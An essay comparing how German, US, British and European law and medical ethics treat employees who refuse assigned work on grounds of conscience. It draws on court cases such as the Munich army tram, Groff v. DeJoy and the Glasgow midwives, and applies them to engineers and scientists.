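An employee does not lose protection just because he could have foreseen the conflict. The shop assistant might have guessed in 2003 that he would handle alcohol, but he had apparently not yet come to hold his strict views. If he had known when he signed the contract that his beliefs would prevent him from doing the work he promised, good faith would normally bar him from relying on them. A pacifist who knowingly joins a firm that makes only missiles would probably fail for this reason, but one who joins a satellite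 company that later wins a missile contract might not.

If the instruction is unfair, refusing it is not a breach of duty, and the employer cannot dismiss the employee for misconduct. But the contract still includes the task, and the employee cannot do part of the work he agreed to. The employer may therefore dismiss him on grounds personal to him, which imply no fault, if it cannot reasonably employ him elsewhere. The court held that such a dismissal is not religious discrimination, because the employer is acting on his inability to do the work, not his religion.

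The employer has to prove that no other work exists, but the employee must at least outline what he could do instead. The employer should normally offer him a suitable vacant post if it needs the post filled. It does not have to make unwilling colleagues swap jobs with him, and if the conflict was foreseeable, it only has to consider the obvious options. In this case, the shop assistant had suggested the bakery and the fruit and vegetable section, and had offered to stay in the drinks section if he could avoid the alcohol. The regional court had not examined any of these options.

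These rules favour scientists at large employers, since a start-up with a single product could dismiss an objector after the ordinary notice period. Highly specialised researchers may also have skills that suit only the project they object to. The duty to look for other work comes from the Dismissal Protection Act, which generally does not cover new recruits or employees of very small firms, so they have much weaker protection.

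According to TH Wildau, an employee who justifiably refuses a task loses her claim to be paid for it, although some legal scholars think she keeps that claim if personal reasons prevented her from working. The loss should be small if the employer reassigns her quickly, but could be considerable if it sends her home during the dispute.

Austrian law seems to be less generous. Its highest court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (1991), held that even if conscience can justify refusing work, the employee must be following an inescapable command of conscience that involves their whole personality. Subjective views about the political order and social justice are not enough. A lifelong pacifist might meet this standard, but an engineer who opposed one government's foreign policy probably would not.

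### Major Pfaff's software

The refusal of Major Florian Pfaff, a German officer, is closer to modern technical work, though he was a soldier and the employment test did not apply to him. According to The Week's *A soldier's right to disobey*, he was working on software to link the armed forces' computer networks when the Iraq war began in 2003. He refused to continue because his superiors could not guarantee that American forces stationed in Germany would not use the software.

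A military court demoted him to captain in February 2004, and the military's lawyer appealed because officials wanted him out of the service. The higher court instead restored his rank. DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* reported that the judges held he could refuse the order even though he had never applied for recognition as a conscientious objector.

Pfaff's contribution to the war was indirect and uncertain, since he was writing general-purpose software that somebody else might use. Many engineers who object to military work are in the same position. The ruling suggests that a German court may take such an objection seriously even from someone sworn to obey orders. But DW links the strong protection for soldiers to the abuses of the Nazi past, and a private employer could argue that this history is less relevant to the work it assigns.

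### The army tram in Munich

A Munich tram driver tested the limits of the German rules in 2026. The driver had been a recognised conscientious objector since 1993 and had worked since 2016 for the city's transport company, which employs about 650 tram drivers. Since August 2024, one of the company's trams has carried an advertisement for the German army, the Bundeswehr, with camouflage colours and a slogan urging people to do what really counts.

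Arbeitsgericht München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026) concerns a tram driver who objected to driving an army tram. In January 2025 he and two colleagues wrote to the management that their consciences would not let them drive it. The company replied that everyone had to drive the vehicle assigned to them. On 30 May his roster included the army tram. He took it over, radioed the dispatcher to say he did not want to drive it, and exchanged it for another tram at the end of the line. Three weeks later the company sent him a written reproof.

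He sued to have the reprimand removed from his file, and the two sides settled that claim. The company had meanwhile asked the court to declare that he was obliged to drive the tram, and the court did so on 20 May 2026. The case is under appeal at the regional labour court in Munich (10 SLa 318/26).

The judges believed that the tram driver's conflict of conscience was real, partly because he had gone to the management before he was rostered to drive any tram with an army advertisement on its sides. They ruled against him because they thought the order affected his conscience only slightly. They reasoned that a pacifist's central concern is armed service, which may mean shooting people, and that an objection carries less weight the further the work is from that. Driving a tram that carried an army advertisement was very far from armed service.

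Frequency also mattered a good deal. The driver had been assigned the army tram once in a year and three-quarters, and the court wrote that it would have to judge regular assignments differently. The court weighed this against the extra work for the company. Excusing one driver would be fairly easy, but the court thought that equal treatment would oblige the company to excuse others among its roughly 5,000 employees. They might object to other advertisements on buses and underground trains, or refuse to repair the vehicles that carried them.

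The argument from equal treatment is not very convincing. A man who has proved a serious conflict of conscience is in a different position from employees who merely dislike an advertisement, and the company could ask each of them for the same proof. Only three tram drivers had objected. The court also measured the driver's burden by how often he had to drive the tram, which was almost never, and the company's by how often it would have to check the roster, which was every day. But a swap had required only a radio call and a change of vehicles at the terminus.

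The Munich court's reasoning is also in some tension with the rule that courts may not judge how weighty a person's conscience is. The court quoted that rule and then ranked the driver's objection by how remote the work was from armed service. It could reply that it was measuring how much the order interfered with his conscience, which the Federal Labour Court permits. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the driver is the best witness to how much driving the tram would trouble him.

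The German constitution protects both freedom of conscience and business freedom. The court found only that, in this case, a rare and minor interference with the driver's freedom of conscience did not outweigh the company's business freedom. The World Socialist Web Site's *German court tramples on freedom of conscience to protect military advertising* (2026) overstates the decision when it accuses the judges of trampling on the constitution by ranking business freedom above conscience.

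Even if the ruling survives the appeal, a researcher on a weapons project would have a fairly good case for refusing, because her work would be much closer to killing than the tram driver's was, and she would do it every day. The case of an engineer who maintains a shared software library that a military team occasionally uses seems closer to the tram driver's.

### Religious belief in the United States

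American law does not generally require employers to consider an employee's conscience. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate religious beliefs and practices, unless this would cause "undue hardship". For decades, many lower courts read the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* to mean that any more than a trivial cost was an undue hardship.

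The Supreme Court raised the standard in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian, delivered post in rural Pennsylvania. When the Postal Service began delivering Amazon parcels on Sundays, he refused to work those shifts. Colleagues had to cover for him, managers disciplined him several times, and he resigned in 2019. The justices unanimously held that, to deny a religious accommodation, an employer must show a burden that is substantial in the overall context of its business. Colleagues' hostility to a religion, or to accommodating it, does not count. An employer that rejects one solution must also consider others, such as voluntary shift swaps. The Court left it to the lower courts to apply this standard to Groff's case.

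Groff objected to working on a particular day, but the same law covers objections to particular tasks. In *Haring v. Blumenthal* (1979), a federal court in Washington sided with a tax official who refused to process applications for tax exemption from organisations whose positions, such as support for abortion, conflicted with his religion. The government had not shown that giving those files to someone else would cause undue hardship. After *Groff*, an employer would find this even harder to show.

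US federal rules also rule out one of the Munich court's arguments. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, says in its regulations that an employer cannot prove hardship merely by assuming that many more people with the same religious practices may ask for the same treatment. The Munich company could point to two other drivers, but most of the refusals the court worried about had not happened.

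An American engineer's main difficulty is showing that her objection is religious, although the legal meaning of the word extends beyond organized religion. During the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court allowed men to avoid military service because of deeply held moral beliefs, even when they, like Elliott Welsh in a 1970 case, did not call those beliefs religious. The EEOC adopted this idea for the workplace. Its definition includes moral or ethical beliefs that a person holds with the strength of traditional religious views, but not social, political or economic philosophies, or personal preferences.

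A secular pacifist therefore has a reasonable claim, while a court may consider an engineer's objection to selling drones to one particular government political. Courts can apply this distinction strictly. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and New Jersey rejected the claim of a hospital worker who had refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might do more harm than good. The judges accepted that he felt strongly but held that his objection was an isolated medical belief, not part of a wider view of life's fundamental questions. An engineer who refuses a project because of its technical risks could easily lose for the same reason.

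### Eddie Thomas and the tank turrets

The Supreme Court considered weapons work in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at a foundry in Indiana. The company closed that department and moved him to one that made tank turrets. He looked for another post, but all the remaining departments made weapons. He asked the company to lay him off, and when it refused he quit. Indiana denied him unemployment benefits because it considered his reason for leaving personal.

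Thomas had said that he could in good conscience produce raw material that might end up in weapons. A friend and fellow Jehovah's Witness saw nothing wrong with making turrets. The state's highest court thought his beliefs were unclear and seemed more like a personal philosophy than a religion. The US Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Thomas had drawn a line and that judges should not call it unreasonable. It also did not matter that other members of his faith drew the line elsewhere.

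This is close to the German view of conscience and is useful to engineers, who often accept general research but refuse a particular application of it. The Munich court, by contrast, was willing to judge for itself how remote a tram was from war. But Burger also wrote that the constitutional guarantee protects only beliefs rooted in religion, and the case concerned what the state owed Thomas after he left. The ruling gave him no right to his old job or to a new one at the foundry.

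He might not have done much better if he had sued the company itself. Title VII does not require an employer to create a job, and every department still open made weapons. A German court that believed him would probably have reached a similar result by allowing the foundry to dismiss him even though he was not at fault.

### Philosophical belief in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical belief alongside religion, from the first day of a job. The leading case, *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), concerned Tim Nicholson, who was head of sustainability at a property company until it made him redundant. He said that it had done so because of his belief that humanity is causing catastrophic climate change and that people have a moral duty to prevent it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify for protection, and set five criteria:

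- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief, and not an opinion based on the information available at present.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It must be reasonably cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

Pacifism should pass, and the tribunal mentioned it as an example. Engineers are more likely to struggle with the rule about opinions. It comes from an earlier case about Andrew McClintock, a magistrate in Sheffield who asked to be excused from cases where he might have to place children with same-sex couples. He argued that there was too little evidence of the effects on the children. The tribunal treated this as an opinion that better evidence might change, and he lost. A scientist who refuses a project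 because the safety data are incomplete would have the same problem, unless she can connect her objection to a deeper moral conviction. Nicholson did so by combining his view of the science with a duty to act.

Recent rulings have made it easier for a belief to qualify for protection. In *Forstater v. CGD Europe* (2021), the appeal tribunal held that only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism fail the last criterion. In *Higgs v. Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal ruled for a school employee who had lost her job over Facebook posts about the teaching of relationships and gender. It held that an employer that dismisses someone for expressing a protected belief in an objectionable way must show that the dismissal was proportionate. However, both cases involved women who had expressed opinions rather than refused assigned tasks.

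Employees who refuse a task have had less success with legal claims. British law has statutory conscience clauses for some health workers but no general duty to accommodate a belief. The employee usually has to claim indirect discrimination, meaning that a rule applied to everyone puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in the London borough of Islington, refused for religious reasons to conduct civil partnerships between same-sex couples. She at first avoided them by swapping duties with colleagues, but the council ended this and disciplined her. The Court of Appeal ruled for the council in 2009, finding that it was entitled to require all its registrars to serve everyone equally.

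The requirement to show that a rule disadvantages a group can also hurt a claimant whose belief is unusual. In 2010 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by Nadia Eweida, a British Airways employee who wanted to wear a visible cross, partly because there was no evidence that the uniform rule disadvantaged other Christians. A pacifist could probably find others who share her belief, but an engineer who has carefully worked out her own objection might be the only person who holds it. A German court would not count that against her.

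### Article 9 of the European Convention

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but states may limit how people act on their beliefs if the limits are lawful and necessary in a democratic society. For a long time, Article 9 offered objectors little help. Law and Pluralism's *Civilian alternative service and total conscientious objection in Germany* summarises a 1977 decision against a Jehovah's Witness who faced four months in prison for refusing even civilian service. At that time, the Convention's supervisory bodies held that Article 9 gave him no right to an exemption. The European Court of Human Rights abandoned that position in *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011).

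At work, the objection must still express a serious and coherent conviction. In *Blumberg v. Germany* (2008), an employer had dismissed a doctor who refused to examine an apprentice because he thought he might be biased. The Strasbourg court declared his complaint inadmissible because his refusal did not express a coherent view on a fundamental problem. The doctor doubted his own impartiality in one examination, so the decision offers little guidance on a pacifist who refuses to design weapons. But professionals who object to a particular task and cannot say what principle lies behind their objection risk the same result.

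The court used to hold that an employee's freedom to resign was enough to satisfy Article 9. In *Eweida and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013), it decided that the chance to change jobs is one factor among others. Eweida won, but Ladele lost, as did Gary McFarlane, a counsellor whose employer dismissed him because it believed he would not give sexual counselling to same-sex couples. The judges gave national authorities wide discretion because both employers were trying to protect other people from discrimination. A pacifist told to work on missiles might have a better chance, because her employer would have no comparable reason. She would still need to persuade the court that her country had failed to strike a fair balance, which would be hard if the company had no other work for her.

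### One refusal under four systems

Suppose a large company hires a researcher to design navigation systems for civilian aircraft and two years later assigns her to a missile project. She is a pacifist but not religious, and she tells her manager at once that she cannot do the work. The table gives the likely results for her and for a colleague who is willing to design missiles but refuses this project because of the government buying them.

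| System | Does her pacifism count? | Does the colleague's objection count? | If a civilian post is vacant | If there is no other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, if she shows that it binds her absolutely | Possibly, if it is a binding moral judgement | The company should normally offer her the post | It may dismiss her with notice and without fault |
| United States, Title VII | Probably, if she holds it as strongly as a religious belief | Probably not, because it looks political | The company must accommodate her unless the burden is substantial | It may dismiss her |
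| Britain, Equality Act | Very probably | Doubtful, because it may be only an opinion | The company would struggle to justify insisting on the missile work | It could probably justify dismissal |
| European Convention, Article 9 | Yes, as a belief | Doubtful, unless it reflects a coherent conviction | National courts must weigh her interests fairly, with wide discretion | The court would probably accept dismissal |

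## Conscientious objection in medicine and how far it compares

Health workers have the clearest legal right to refuse lawful work on moral grounds. An American surgeon or a British midwife can cite a statute about the procedure she objects to, while a pacifist engineer has to rely on general rules about belief and discrimination. Medical writers call such refusal conscientious objection and have argued about it for decades. Hospitals also have long experience of running services that some of their staff won't provide.

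### Conscience clauses in America and Britain

In 1973, the year the US Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide, Congress passed the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Sterilization or abortion*, a hospital that accepts certain federal health funds may not discriminate in employment, promotion or dismissal against health workers who refuse to help with an abortion or sterilisation because of their "religious beliefs or moral convictions". Workers who have lawfully carried out these procedures are also protected. Unlike Title VII, the text has no undue hardship defence. It also has no exception for emergencies and does not require objectors to refer patients elsewhere.

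Congress extended the law to research in 1974. An institution with a biomedical or behavioural research grant from the federal health department (HHS) may not discriminate against "health care personnel" who refuse any lawful research activity on moral grounds. Under another clause, no "individual" who objects on moral grounds may be required to assist with any part of a research activity funded by the department's programmes. A statistician or programmer on such a study could probably rely on that clause, although it does not mention dismissal or promotion. The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces these rules, according to HHS's *Guidance on Nondiscrimination Protections under the Church Amendments*.

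This is the closest American law comes to a general right of conscience for scientists, but it depends on federal funding. Grace Pierce stopped work on loperamide a year after the extension, and the clauses could have protected her only if her employer or the project received qualifying federal funds. They do not protect an engineer who designs aircraft.

Britain's Abortion Act 1967 covers less work. Under section 4, nobody has a contractual or statutory duty to "participate in any treatment authorised by this Act" to which they have a conscientious objection. The objector has to prove that the objection is conscientious, though in Scotland a sworn statement is enough. The right does not apply to treatment necessary to save a pregnant woman's life or to prevent grave permanent injury to her health. The law gives a similar right for some fertility procedures, and Sheather (2018), in *What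 role for conscientious objection in medicine?*, saw no good reason to extend it further. He was ethics manager at the British Medical Association but was giving his own opinion.

### The Glasgow midwives

The leading case on section 4 is the UK Supreme Court's *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan and another* (2014). Doogan and Wood were experienced midwives and practising Catholics at the Southern General Hospital in Glasgow. Each had told the health board about her objection to abortion when she started on the labour ward, in 1988 and 1992, and for years other staff took over any tasks that troubled them. Both became co-ordinators, who run the ward during a shift. When the board reorganised the city's maternity hospitals, the two midwives feared that more abortions would come to their ward. There were just under 60 abortions a year, against about 6,000 births.

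The board accepted that the two women need not look after these patients themselves, but insisted that they delegate to, supervise and support the midwives who did. The two women lost before one Scottish judge and then won before three others, who thought the right should extend to "any involvement in the process of treatment". In December 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the board.

Lady Hale reasoned that the treatment runs from the first dose of the drugs that induce labour to the delivery of the foetus and placenta, and includes nursing care during that time. She thought Parliament was unlikely to have had in mind the hospital managers, caterers and cleaners whose work makes abortions easier to provide, and concluded that participating in the treatment means taking part in a "hands-on" capacity. The House of Lords had already held that section 4 did not entitle a health-centre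 secretary named Janaway to refuse to type a letter referring a patient for a possible abortion.

The two sides had agreed on a list of 13 tasks that a co-ordinator performs. Lady Hale went through them one by one, and some of the distinctions she drew are very fine.

| Co-ordinator's task | May she refuse it under section 4? |
|---|---|
| Booking the patient into the ward | No |
| Assigning a midwife to her | No |
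| Arranging cover for that midwife's break | No |
| Covering the break herself | Yes |
| Advising the midwife whether to give another round of drugs | Yes |
| Passing on the midwife's judgement that something is wrong | No |
| Forming that judgement herself | Yes |
| Paging an anaesthetist | No |
| Being present to help with a forceps delivery | Yes |

Doogan and Wood believed that any involvement made them accomplices. Christopher Kutz's account of complicity gives that belief some support, since a co-ordinator who assigns the midwife is plainly doing her part in something the ward does together. The court decided only what Parliament had meant by "participate", not whether they were right about complicity.

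The ruling also left employers free to accommodate objections that section 4 does not protect. The section does not cover the certificates that two doctors must sign before an abortion, but health service contracts in practice excuse doctors who object to signing them. The midwives could still argue in an employment tribunal that the board should have adjusted their jobs to suit their beliefs.

### Should doctors be allowed to object?

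The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued bluntly against these laws. In *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006), he wrote that people who won't offer legal and beneficial care because it conflicts with their values "should not be doctors". According to Bioethics Today's *Julian Savulescu on "Conscientious Objection" by Physicians*, he would take away the licences of doctors who compromise care for such reasons.

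In *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying*, Savulescu and Schuklenk (2016) developed the argument that society gives doctors a monopoly over certain services, and that once it makes one of those services legal and part of medicine, patients gain a right to it that a doctor may not deny them. They point out that she chose the profession and that many other people would gladly have taken her place. In their view, she can campaign against a law she thinks is wrong and try to persuade her patients, but in the end she must provide the service.

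Savulescu and Schuklenk apply this to their own convictions. They think it deeply wrong to bury or burn organs that could save up to ten lives, but they say doctors who agree should still respect a patient's refusal to donate. They also doubt that anyone can separate respectable objections from the rest. Some doctors sincerely believe that people over 80 have had a fair innings and should not receive life-prolonging treatment. If sincerity is the test, it is hard to see why a hospital should accommodate an objection to abortion but not this one.

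Their argument assumes that the service is good, which is often what the objector denies. Oderberg (2018) made this point in *Response from David Oderberg to Against Conscientious Objection in Health Care*, and complained that the phrase "personal moral values" belittles what may be a deeply held ethical principle. The argument also proves less than it seems to, because a patient's right to care is compatible with excusing one doctor as long as another provides it, as Myskja and Magelssen (2018) observed in *Conscientious objection to intentional killing*.

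Sweden gives employees no legal right to conscientious objection, and Finland reportedly makes no provision for it in abortion. Savulescu and Schuklenk report that neither country has had trouble recruiting doctors, and that no data suggest reluctant doctors there give worse care. A lack of data is weak evidence about the quality of care, but the fear of a shortage of doctors seems to have been exaggerated.

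Many defenders of conscientious objection accept conditions on it, and they usually start from moral integrity. The American bioethicist Mark Wicclair argues that a person forced to act against a core moral belief can commit an act of "self-betrayal" and suffer lasting guilt and loss of self-respect. Bernard Williams made a similar point about George the chemist. The abstract of *When should conscientious objection be accepted?* (2012) also starts from moral integrity and combines it with criteria that an objection must meet. The philosopher Dan Brock defended a compromise in which an objecting doctor tells the patient about the service and refers her to someone willing to provide it, as long as this doesn't burden her unreasonably.

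Myskja and Magelssen think integrity alone supports only a "moral courtesy", which an employer should extend when it can do so without seriously burdening others. They would create a legal right to refuse only for people who reasonably regard the procedure as the intentional killing of a human being. They argue that nobody can prove such a person wrong, that liberal democracies owe something to moral minorities, and that these societies have long treated killing as a special case, for example by excusing pacifists from military service. Under this right, patients might have to wait or travel further, but they would still get the treatment.

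A few writers would allow conscientious objection more widely, and their best argument concerns referral. A doctor who believes that abortion kills a person will take little comfort in having only to refer the patient to someone who will perform it. Savulescu and Schuklenk agree that referral makes no sense to the objector, but they conclude that she should leave the specialty. Christopher Cowley, the philosopher they were answering, replied that a GP who refers a patient merely describes what a colleague is willing to do, and is not responsible for that colleague's free choices.

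Cowley's reply goes a little too far, since a referral does help the patient get the abortion. But by Lepora and Goodin's measure the contribution is slight, because it is remote from the act and easy to replace. Many objectors can accept making it, even if Doogan and Wood could not. Sheather's opposite rule, that no claim of conscience may burden people who seek lawful treatment, is too strict. Every referral takes some of the patient's time, so the rule would allow almost no objection. The conditional view is the most persuasive of these positions because it takes the size of the burden into account. It works only if somebody else is willing and near enough to help.

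### The usual conditions

Under professional rules, doctors who object to a treatment are usually expected to give notice, make sure patients learn about their options, refer them to someone else and help in an emergency. The UK's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, advises them to discuss an objection with employers and colleagues, and to tell patients about it, in advance. Many American physicians, however, believe they have no duty to make sure patients learn about their options, according to studies cited in *Truth Behind Conscientious Objection in Medicine*. Lady Hale derived the duty to refer from the duty of care, reasoning that a professional who has taken on a patient needs a good reason for not treating her, and that if the reason is conscience, someone without that objection should take over.

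Some conditions on conscientious objection protect colleagues. Myskja and Magelssen suggest that an objector should take over unpopular tasks from those who cover for her. In Norway, a clinic may refuse to hire more objectors to abortion if it already has as many as it can manage.

It is less clear whether objectors should have to justify their beliefs. Żuradzki, in *Conscientious objection in healthcare*, thinks they should disclose their reasons and that somebody should evaluate those reasons before or after the refusal. He rejects the common view that no institution may judge reasons of conscience. Myskja and Magelssen want objectors to get the facts right and to put their case in terms that people of other faiths, or none, can understand. For example, some doctors refuse to fit contraceptive coils because they believe the device can end an early pregnancy, and Myskja and Magelssen think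 the case for refusing depends heavily on whether it can.

German and American courts are wary, for good reasons, of judging whether a belief is correct. A panel that judged beliefs would probably favour articulate people with conventional views. But those reasons don't apply to factual claims. A hospital can respect a midwife's belief about the moral status of an embryo and still check her claims about how a device works.

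### What happens when many people object

The interveners in the Glasgow case warned that a broad right to object would endanger access to abortion, while the midwives warned that they would lose jobs under a narrow one. The Supreme Court said it had no evidence to settle the matter. Some evidence is available from Italy, where objection is very common and the government publishes figures on it. In 2023, 57.1% of Italian gynaecologists, 35.1% of anaesthetists and 30.9% of non-medical staff were objectors, according to the health ministry's latest report to parliament (Ministero della Salute, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge*, 2026). The share of gynaecologists was down from 60.5% the year before.

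Women had 65,746 abortions that year, 92.5% of them in their home region. About 80% took place within two weeks of the woman receiving her certificate, up from about 60% in 2011. Doctors who do not object performed an average of 0.8 abortions a week each, down from 3.1 in 1983, because there are fewer abortions and the number of doctors willing to perform them has grown by a third since 2014. The ministry concludes that any remaining problems probably come from how regions organise the service, not from the number of objectors.

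The ministry's own figures give some reason to doubt this. Only 61% of hospitals with an obstetrics or gynaecology department perform abortions, and in Campania only 27% do. In Molise one hospital serves the whole region, and each willing gynaecologist there performs 5.9 abortions a week, seven times the national average. The ministry attributes the shorter waits mainly to the spread of abortion by drugs, which would have shortened waits regardless of how many doctors objected. It also acknowledges that abortions at 11 or 12 weeks, nearly a tenth of the total, reflect services that are too scarce or too poor.

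Italian critics have long distrusted these averages. Blitz Quotidiano's *Aborto in Italia, 7 ginecologi su 10 sono obiettori* reported that Laiga, an association of gynaecologists who support the abortion law, had repeatedly disputed the workload figures. Adnkronos' *Che fine ha fatto la relazione annuale sull’aborto?* complained that the reports arrive late and leave gaps. The average includes 196 gynaecologists who don't object but perform no abortions, though leaving them out would raise it only to about 0.9. A more serious limitation is that it counts only procedures. A doctor who does all of a hospital's abortions may resent that her work is less varied or that she can't take a holiday, even if she does only a few a week.

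For an employer, the overall share of objectors probably matters less than whether each site has enough people willing to do the work. A high rate of objection that is manageable across a country can still be a serious problem in one town.

### Refusals that protect the patient

In all these cases the patient wants the service. Occasionally a health worker refuses to do something to a person who does not want it, and the clearest example is refusing to take part in an execution. This refusal takes nothing from the prisoner, and Myskja and Magelssen treat it as reasonable, like refusing to fight in a war.

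In July 2014, a US Navy nurse refused to force-feed prisoners on hunger strike at Guantánamo Bay. According to the Miami Herald's *Navy reinstates nurse who refused to force-feed at Guantánamo*, when a prisoner would not drink a nutritional shake, staff strapped him into a restraint chair and passed the shake into his stomach through a tube in his nose. The nurse was a lieutenant who had joined the Navy as a submariner in 1996, and his name has never become public. A Syrian prisoner who overheard his refusal said that the nurse had at first excused men who were ill, and later declined to take part at all.

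The Navy first tried to punish the nurse without a trial. When he asked for a court-martial, officials dropped the charges and began proceedings to discharge him instead, according to Military Times' *Navy will not discharge Guantanamo nurse* (2015). The Navy ended those proceedings in May 2015. The Defense Department then moved to revoke his security clearance. Without it, he could not use the computers he needed to treat patients.

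The nurse had unusually strong support. PRI's *Pentagon decides not to punish Navy nurse who refused to force-feed* (2015) reported that the American Medical Association and the World Medical Association reject force-feeding, and that the American Nurses Association wrote to the defence secretary on his behalf. Physicians for Human Rights noted that the nurses' association also gave him an ethics award while his clearance was under threat. In early 2016 the Navy's surgeon general wrote in his defence. He got his clearance back that April and returned to work at a clinic in New England, where he was due to retire in December with 20 years' service.

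He kept his career, but it took nearly two years and the support of several national organisations. The force-feeding continued without him, and in 2016 lawyers for the prisoners said the camp was still force-feeding seven or eight men.

Savulescu and Schuklenk, who would allow almost no conscientious objection in medicine, applaud this nurse. They argue that force-feeding a competent person who refuses it is not part of nursing, so he was upholding the standards of his profession. That distinction is sound only if the profession has the right standards. BioEdge reports that Shimon Glick, an Israeli professor, answered Savulescu's 2006 article by asking what doctors should do in countries that use torture. If the medical association in such a country approved of torture, a doctor who objected could appeal only to her conscience.

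### How engineers differ from doctors

An engineer who refuses to finish an unsafe product is more like the Navy nurse than like a doctor who won't prescribe contraception. The engineer's employer loses time and money, but the people who would have used the product are better off, so the main complaint against medical objectors, that they deny patients something they are entitled to, does not apply to her. That complaint does apply to some refusals in research, such as that of the German doctors who would not develop the anti-nausea drug, which might have delayed a medicine for cancer patients. Similarly, an engineer who stopped working on the safety interlocks for munitions equipment could have endangered the crews.

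The argument from monopoly does not apply to most scientists and programmers, because anyone may write software or run a simulation. It applies to some extent to licensed engineers. If the law requires an engineer's seal and only one engineer in the district can give it, her refusal could deprive a town of a lawful clinic. A few researchers are just as hard to replace because of what they know, but society never granted them an exclusive right in return for a promise to serve, so they owe employers less than doctors owe patients.

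Medical conscience clauses work fairly well because an abortion involves one patient, in one place, over a few days. Even so, the UK Supreme Court had to go through 13 tasks to decide who takes part. Work on a weapon may involve thousands of people over ten years. A hands-on test would presumably protect the programmer who writes the guidance software, but not the payroll clerk or the manager who assigns the programmers. It is much harder to say whether it would protect someone like Major Pfaff, whose general-purpose software might or might not have helped in a war.

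Savulescu and Schuklenk think it makes no moral difference how directly a person contributes, which gives engineers an unexpected argument. If ten members of a firing squad all hit the prisoner's heart at the same instant, none is only a tenth responsible, and anyone who thinks the execution unjust should refuse to fire even though the other nine will. Jonathan Glover would disagree about the size of each share, at least where harm is a matter of degree, since he gave each of his bandits a fraction of the blame. On either view, an engineer cannot excuse her part because it was small. But if the law also counted small parts, nearly everyone on a large project could claim a right to refuse, and few legislatures would accept that.

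The contested procedures in medicine are also few and well known. A student who objects to abortion can choose a specialty where she will never be asked to perform one, and an employer can ask about objections at the interview. The British Pregnancy Advisory Service, which runs abortion clinics, refuses to employ anyone who objects. A missile manufacturer could fairly do the same, but a civilian satellite company can hardly screen out applicants who would object to military contracts it has not yet won.

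Savulescu and Schuklenk would reply that medicine changes too, perhaps beyond recognition over a 40-year career, and that what doctors expected at the start should not determine what they have to do later. But they say society decides the scope of medical practice. An engineer's work may change because a sales department has found a new customer, which gives her much less reason to defer.

### When the objection is about risk

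Engineers often refuse work because they think something will go wrong, and medical ethics has had trouble with refusals of that kind. Wicclair separates conscience-based refusals, which rest on a person's core moral beliefs, from professional ones, which rest on clinical norms. He thinks acting against a clinical norm is distressing but does not threaten someone's moral identity the way acting against a core moral belief does.

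In *Professional and conscience-based refusals*, Magelssen (2017) challenged this distinction with a case from a small Norwegian town. A psychiatrist took a part-time job at a clinic where he prescribed buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, to a few patients. He also treated people with chronic psychosis, for whom such drugs are usually very harmful. One of these patients told him who had supplied him with buprenorphine, and the psychiatrist recognized the name as one of his patients at the clinic. A few days later the seller came in for his usual prescription. The psychiatrist wrote it, had "a terrible feeling of guilt and complicity", and asked the clinic to excuse him from this work.

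An ethics committee advised the clinic to accommodate him if it could, but the Norwegian Medical Association thought his reasons were too medical and too social to count as conscientious. He was the clinic's only doctor, and the nearest alternative was an hour away by bus. He kept prescribing, very reluctantly, and did not renew his contract when it ended some months later.

Magelssen argued that the psychiatrist's integrity was as much at stake as that of any objector to abortion. The psychiatrist did not think such prescriptions were wrong in general, and he could not have warned anyone in advance, because the conflict arose from facts he learned on the job. Magelssen thought the psychiatrist had a moral claim to accommodation, though the lack of a colleague to take over might outweigh it. But Magelssen did not want a legal right to refuse in such situations, because it would give professionals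 too much power over patients and employers.

Many engineers' refusals resemble the psychiatrist's. An engineer may have no objection to aircraft in general and still refuse to approve a particular wing. If she approved it against her judgment and it failed, the technical nature of her reasons would not lessen her guilt. Magelssen is surely right about this, and his argument counts against courts that give technical objections less weight than religious ones.

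However, a dispute about risk calls for a different response. A hospital can deal with a midwife's objection to abortion by excusing her from the procedure, since nobody expects the hospital to settle whether abortion is wrong. If an engineer refuses to work on an aircraft wing because she thinks it is unsafe, moving her to other work respects her conscience but doesn't address the possible danger. The company should also have someone competent examine her evidence. If the examination shows that she was mistaken, she may be willing to do the work after all. Someone who objects to abortion rarely changes her mind in this way.

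### Which medical conditions transfer

Most of the conditions on medical objectors are reasonable for engineers and scientists too, though some need adapting.

| Condition in medicine | For engineers and scientists |
|---|---|
| Give notice early | Transfers when the conflict is foreseeable. Otherwise, speak up as soon as it arises |
| Tell the patient about the options | Transfers as a duty to tell the employer what is wrong and suggest alternatives |
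| Refer to a willing colleague | Transfers only in part |
| Help in an emergency | Transfers. Don't stop at a point where stopping would itself endanger people |
| Explain the objection | Transfers. An objection about risk also needs evidence |
| Make it up to colleagues | Transfers |
| Limit the number of objectors | Transfers only where the public depends on the service |

A doctor's duty to refer applies poorly to engineers because it rests on a duty to the patient. An engineer's strongest duty is often to the public, and she would hardly serve it by finding someone else to approve a wing she thinks will break. The employer can look for a replacement itself. She does owe an honest handover that includes her reasons for refusing, so that whoever takes the job knows about the suspected fault. Ontario already requires employers to give that kind of warning when a worker refuses dangerous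 work.

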